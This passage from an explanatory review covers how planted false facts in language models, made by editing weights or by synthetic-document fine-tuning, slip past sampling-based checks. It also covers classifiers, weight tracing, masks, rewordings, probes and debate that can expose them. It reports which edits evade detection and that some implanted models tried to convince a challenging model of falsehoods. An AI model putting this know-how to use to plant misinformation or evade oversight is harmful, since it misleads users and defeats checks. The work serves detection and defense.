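Confident errors are also rarer in unedited models, affecting perhaps one or two in a hundred of the facts that Mistral knew, while most ROME edits produce a confident wrong answer on the edit prompt. The errors in unedited models therefore support one part of the deduction, that real models can give false answers consistently enough to pass a semantic entropy check, but they can't show how many edited facts would pass. Measuring that would require editing a set of facts, sampling answers to each question and comparing the scores with those of true facts the same model knows.

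### Would the rise in variation give an edit away?

Gu and colleagues found that responses vary more after a single edit, by about a third to a half in most of their zsRE tests. A check for disagreement might therefore seem able to catch edited facts.

But their measure is the change from the same model's score before the edit, whereas a check compares one score with a fixed threshold. If semantic entropy rose by 50%, only answers that began above 0.40 nats would cross a threshold of 0.6 nats, and the model was already fairly unsure about those.

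A user who downloads an edited model usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. A user who has both can ask them where the Eiffel Tower is and see that the answers differ, which is simpler than measuring how much each model's answers vary.

The rise in variation also can't be used to separate false edits from true ones, because variation rose on zsRE too, where all the edit targets are correct. Even a monitor that could detect the rise reliably would flag corrected facts along with false ones.

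The objection has some merit for rewordings. Part of the variation that Gu and colleagues measured is between six versions of a question, some of which may bring back the old answer. Both checks would normally miss that part because they repeat a single prompt. The exception is when semantic entropy breaks a paragraph into new questions. If the rest of the rise comes from samples of a single prompt that disagree about the answer itself, the edits are weaker than the deduction assumes, and a check would catch some of them. The results don't include separate figures for the two parts, so we can't tell how many.

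## Which other checks can expose an edited fact?

The high confidence that lets an edited fact pass a sampling-based check can also reveal the edit. ROME usually makes its edit target more probable than the facts a model learned in training, and a program trained on labelled examples of both can learn to tell them apart. Other checks involve searching the weights for traces of an edit, asking about the fact in a different way, or comparing the answer with another model's answer or a document.

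### A classifier that treats high confidence as suspicious

*Has this Fact been Edited?* trains a simple classifier (AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees) to label facts as edited or unedited. The classifier uses only paraphrase prompts, because a user wouldn't know the edit prompt. For each prompt, it receives the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, the model's last hidden state, or both. The training set has 126 facts, half of them edited, and performance begins to level off after about 50 facts.

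The table gives F1 scores for the version that uses probabilities alone. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged facts that are edits) with recall (the share of edits that the classifier flags). Guessing scores about 50 here.

| Method and model | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 86.7 | 75.6 |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 67.5 | 76.2 |

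With hidden states alone, the classifier did about as well for ROME in GPT-J (96.8 and 86.0) but worse for MEMIT (80.2 and 65.3). A control classifier trained on the same facts in the unedited models scored between 46 and 51 with probabilities as input, so the signal comes from the editing and not from the choice of facts.

These results are compatible with the argument that sampling-based checks miss edited facts. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT treat agreement between samples as a sign of reliability, so an answer with a probability of 99% looks safer than one with 50%. The classifier is trained on labelled examples, in which a very high probability often indicates an edit. When it works from probabilities, it doesn't receive the answer, so it can't check whether the answer is true. In three of the four rows, it detects zsRE edits, whose targets are all correct, better than it detects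 the false edits in CounterFact.

A developer could try to get the same effect by reversing a sampling-based check, so that it flags answers on which the samples agree too closely. But ten samples barely distinguish a probability of 95% from one of 99%. All ten match 60% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. A reversed check would also flag the facts that the model has learned best.

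The classifier could make that mistake too, and false alarms matter more in practice than the F1 scores suggest, because the test sets seem to be about half edited facts, whereas a real model might have only a few. For ROME edits from CounterFact in GPT-J, precision was 89.3% and recall 89.2%, which implies that the classifier flagged about 11% of unedited facts. If 10 facts in 1,000 were edits, it would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 106 unedited facts. At those rates, a flag is a reason to look a fact up but isn't evidence that it is false.

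To run the classifier, a user needs the model's probabilities or hidden states and labelled edits made by the same method. The edits can come from a related model. A classifier trained on edits to GPT-2 XL scored 95 on ROME edits to an instruction-trained version of that model, compared with 96.6 on GPT-2 XL itself. When the dataset also changed, scores for ROME and MEMIT ranged from 70 to 91. For MALMEN, which raises probabilities less, one score fell to 6.8.

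The scores don't cover edits that failed on the paraphrase, and the paper leaves open whether a classifier trained on one editing method would recognise edits made with another.

### Tests on newer models

Two later papers apply the same idea to models newer than GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, though with different kinds of edits. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for edits made in the prompt with IKE. Their classifier used only the ten highest next-token probabilities and had an F1 of 83.0 on Llama 3.1 (8B).

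The unedited examples were plain questions, while the edited ones began with a new fact and several worked examples. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the effect of any long introduction with examples, including a harmless one. A fairer control would put the same kind of introduction, with a true fact, before the unedited questions.

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish ordinary factual updates from harmful edits, such as misinformation and bias, and from unedited answers. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and two older models with three editing methods that don't depend on a named subject, which excluded ROME and MEMIT. The average F1 across all experiments was 0.745, where 1 is perfect.

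Some of that success does not depend on traces of editing. With one editing method on Llama 3.1, a classifier that read only the question and the answer scored 0.771, and adding token probabilities raised the score to as much as 0.861. A classifier can recognise an offensive answer from its words, whether or not editing produced it, but it can't pick out "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" that way unless it knows where the tower is.

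These classifiers had the most trouble with unedited facts, which they tended to label as edits. Li and colleagues think the classifier called one unedited answer an edit because the answer's first five tokens all had probabilities above 92%. The classifier also labeled a harmful edit about tax fraud as unedited, perhaps because the answer's first two tokens had probabilities of only 6% and 21%.

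Commercial providers also limit access to the token probabilities that some checks need. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 highest probabilities for each token, Grok returned 8 and Claude returned none. A check that uses ten probabilities could run on the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, but one that needs 1,000 could not run on any of the four.

### Looking for the edit in the weights

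A user who has both the edited model and the original can subtract one set of weights from the other. If a single ROME edit is the only change, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where it is a column vector times a row vector. This proves that someone edited the model, but it doesn't show whether the new fact is true. If someone has also fine-tuned the model, the edit is mixed in with many other changes.

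Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover the edit target, such as "Rome", from the edited weights without the edit prompt or the original weights. Their method, EditScope, feeds the model five meaningless tokens in place of a question. For each of 600 edited matrices, it inserts the matrix and trains another part of the model so that the model outputs that edit's target. The trained model should then output the correct target when given a matrix from an edit it hasn't seen.

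They also tried to undo edits. A *singular value decomposition* writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A ROME edit is itself rank-one, so a large edit should appear among the first few pieces, and removing the first k pieces should remove it. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece was almost parallel to the edit, but in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several pieces.

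The table shows the share of edit targets that EditScope recovered and the share of prompts on which removing pieces restored the original model's next token. Each edit changes a single fact from CounterFact.

| Method and model | Edit target recovered | Edit target recovered, new relations | Original output restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |
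| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 83.4% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, Mistral (7B) | 66.2% | 61.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 2.8% | 0.1% | 64% |

The last column is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever k worked best on the test facts, which a user wouldn't know. The best k was 15 for ROME in Llama 3 and 2,162 for AlphaEdit.

EditScope works on most ROME edits in newer models but misses nearly all AlphaEdit ones. Youssef and colleagues attribute its success with ROME to overfitting, which makes the edit target unusually prominent in the weights, and they think AlphaEdit avoids this overfitting. If they are right, an edit designed to leave the model less than nearly certain of the new fact might also be harder to trace.

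Recovering "Rome" narrows the search but doesn't reveal which fact changed. EditScope also needs hundreds of practice edits to the same model, which probably requires a clean copy. Someone with a clean copy could compare the weights directly, so EditScope is most useful for learning what an edit makes the model output.

Another test in the same paper needs neither practice edits nor a suspected fact. Youssef and colleagues had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages with 0 to 15 pieces removed from the matrix, then counted the distinct continuations of each passage. The average was 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with a ROME-edited one in GPT-J, compared with 1.36 and 1.84 in Llama 3.

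This check also relies on disagreement, but between versions of the weights. The edit should be mostly absent from versions with several pieces removed. One extension would be to ask where the Eiffel Tower is, with and without the top pieces, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. With 15 pieces removed from ROME-edited Llama 3, only 6.5% of edits remained, so the answer would usually change. Before relying on this, a developer would need to know how often answers to unedited questions also change.

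### Weights that many edits share

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a *mask*, which sets some entries of the edited matrix to zero. For ROME, they fitted one mask to 3,000 separate edits, training it to make the old answer more probable than the new one, remove few weights, and keep the model's other predictions close to the original. They then applied it to 1,700 unseen edits. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on one batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another.

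| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer beats new one | Top answer same as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the old answer beat the new one on at most 7.2% of the edits. The ROME mask also worked on kinds of facts absent from its training, where it reversed 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

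Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit suppresses the old fact instead of erasing it. In their account, the edited layer amplifies its signal, and attention blocks in later layers respond so strongly that the model stops giving the old answer. The mask removes the extra attention and leaves most of the later feed-forward activity unchanged. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that the old answer can return when the prompt mentions it.

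It may also explain why one classifier can recognise edits to many different facts, since edits that work in much the same way should leave similar traces. The trace can be large. GPT-2 XL gave the original facts an average probability of 4.5% before editing, but gave the new ones 87% after ROME and 61% after MEMIT. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.2 are all below 0.02%, which is too low for edits that nearly always succeeded, so the measurement there probably used the wrong token.

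The mask could be used as a check in the same way as removing the top pieces. A user would ask the question with and without the mask and treat a changed answer as suspicious. This requires the weights and a set of practice edits to the same model and layer. On the test edits, the check would have missed between a fifth and a third of the cases by the looser measure. Applying the mask to MEMIT-edited Llama 3.2 also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.8 to 12.5, so the check could raise false alarms by disturbing other knowledge.

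Holmov and colleagues suggest that the mask could also protect a model from future edits. With the mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. However, more than a third of edits still worked, and someone trying to plant a falsehood could try again with another wording or layer.

### Changing the question

Users who see only a model's text can still vary what they ask. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this on an unedited GPT-3 model in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. They asked each question normally, then asked it again and started the model's answer with "I am not sure but it could be". On one set of about 1,000 questions, the second answer matched the first 88% of the time when the first was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. On another set, the figures were 90% and 43%.

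One extra query therefore exposed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also flagged about one right answer in ten. It would probably do much worse on ROME edits, because the added words come after the subject's name and leave the key unchanged.

Rewordings that change the subject's name, or the words before it, are more likely to expose an edit. For example, a user could ask about "the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair" instead of the Eiffel Tower. This check requires access only to the model's text, but it misses any edit that carries over to the new description. If the two answers conflict, the user must still decide which to believe.

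Questions about a fact's consequences can also expose an edit, because the edit may change the answer to one question without changing the answers that follow from it. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, visitors would still need euros, but the nearest airport, the local language and the river beside it would be different. If a model says the tower is in Rome but also says it stands beside the Seine, its answers are inconsistent.

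### How deeply does a model hold an edited fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into tests for what they call *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in training. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 (70B), which is much larger than the models in most editing research. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer declining to join a rival league in 2022, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

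They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- A system prompt told the model that the fact was true. They wrote 20 and kept the most persuasive.
- AlphaEdit rewrote the weights.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers asked for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses.

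Prompting and synthetic documents usually changed the answers to these indirect questions, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without a coherent set of related beliefs. Hase and colleagues saw a similar failure in their tiny model.

Slocum and colleagues next put the model under pressure by telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, or by asking it to find the error in a passage that supported the implanted fact. Under this pressure, the model stopped affirming facts introduced by prompts or AlphaEdit. It mostly kept affirming facts from synthetic documents, except for the most absurd ones. The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

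Letting a model reason for longer didn't help either. A separate experiment used synthetic documents to implant six facts in Qwen3 (32B), a model that reasons at length before answering. Allowing the model up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to how often it gave the false answer.

Finally, they used *truth probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. When a fact was implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents, a standard probe usually classified it as true and the original as false, but AlphaEdit again did poorly.

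The training examples for a stricter probe of Llama 3.1 (8B) also included implanted facts, both true and false. The probe identified most of the false implanted facts, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were the most plausible facts from synthetic documents: all the events set after the model's training data ended, and three of the five set shortly before. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may respond to quirks of the training documents, so telling two kinds of fact apart doesn't prove that the model disbelieves one of them.

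The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit. Each "fact" was a story of several paragraphs, which Slocum and colleagues broke into single-sentence edits, whereas locate-then-edit methods were designed for one subject, relation and object at a time. Slocum and colleagues did not report results for ROME or MEMIT, so the finding extends to those methods only by analogy, although EVOKE and the negation tests support the same conclusion.

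Even so, the result matters for detection because EditScope almost never traces AlphaEdit edits. An edit that leaves little trace in the weights may still fail when someone asks about its consequences. By contrast, a false fact taught through thousands of documents can pass repeated sampling, related questions, self-criticism and, if it is plausible enough, the stricter probe. Behavioural tests need only the model's text, while the probes need its hidden states and statements known to be true or false.

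### Asking a second model

An edit changes one copy of one model, so asking a model from another developer the same question is a simple way to expose it. If the edited model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the other model should still put it in Paris. CounterFact gives a rough idea of how often this could work. Before editing, Llama 3 (8B) ranked the true answer above the false one in about 92% of the records that Fang and colleagues tested. The model was choosing between two given answers, so it would probably answer fewer questions correctly in its own words.

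Slocum and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue with the edited model for four turns, pointing out contradictions that the false fact creates. Models often gave up false facts that came from a prompt, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed under this challenge. Models trained on synthetic documents usually held their position, and some tried to convince Claude that it was wrong.

In that experiment, Claude was told to argue that the implanted fact was false. A user who doesn't know which facts are false would have to challenge true ones too, and a model that gives way easily might abandon some of those. Debate is therefore a useful check only if models defend true facts more firmly than edited ones.

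Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model requires no access to the first model's weights or probabilities. The comparison will miss an edit if the second model was built from the same edited download, lacks the fact, or learned the same error from the web. It will also flag some correct edits, such as recent election results, if the second model's training data predate them.

### Checking against documents

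When models disagree, a reliable document can show which one is right. Manakul and colleagues found that using Wikipedia articles in place of SelfCheckGPT's samples was barely better at detecting GPT-3's inaccurate sentences, but their test involved no edited facts. The improvement should be much larger for a strong edit.

An unedited model or a person should compare the answer with the source. Giving the documents to the edited model and asking it to reconsider is risky because, as Anand found, many edits can damage its judgement of evidence.

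*Has this Fact been Edited?* argues for detecting edits directly, partly because fact-checking systems need separate labelled data and models for each purpose. Fact-checking also fails when no document covers the claim, or when the document is wrong or out of date. But it is the only one of these checks that tests the answer against something outside any model. With a current source, it would accept a correct update that an edit detector flags, and it would reject the wrong answer "Rome" whether it came from an edit, a bad training document or a chance error in sampling.
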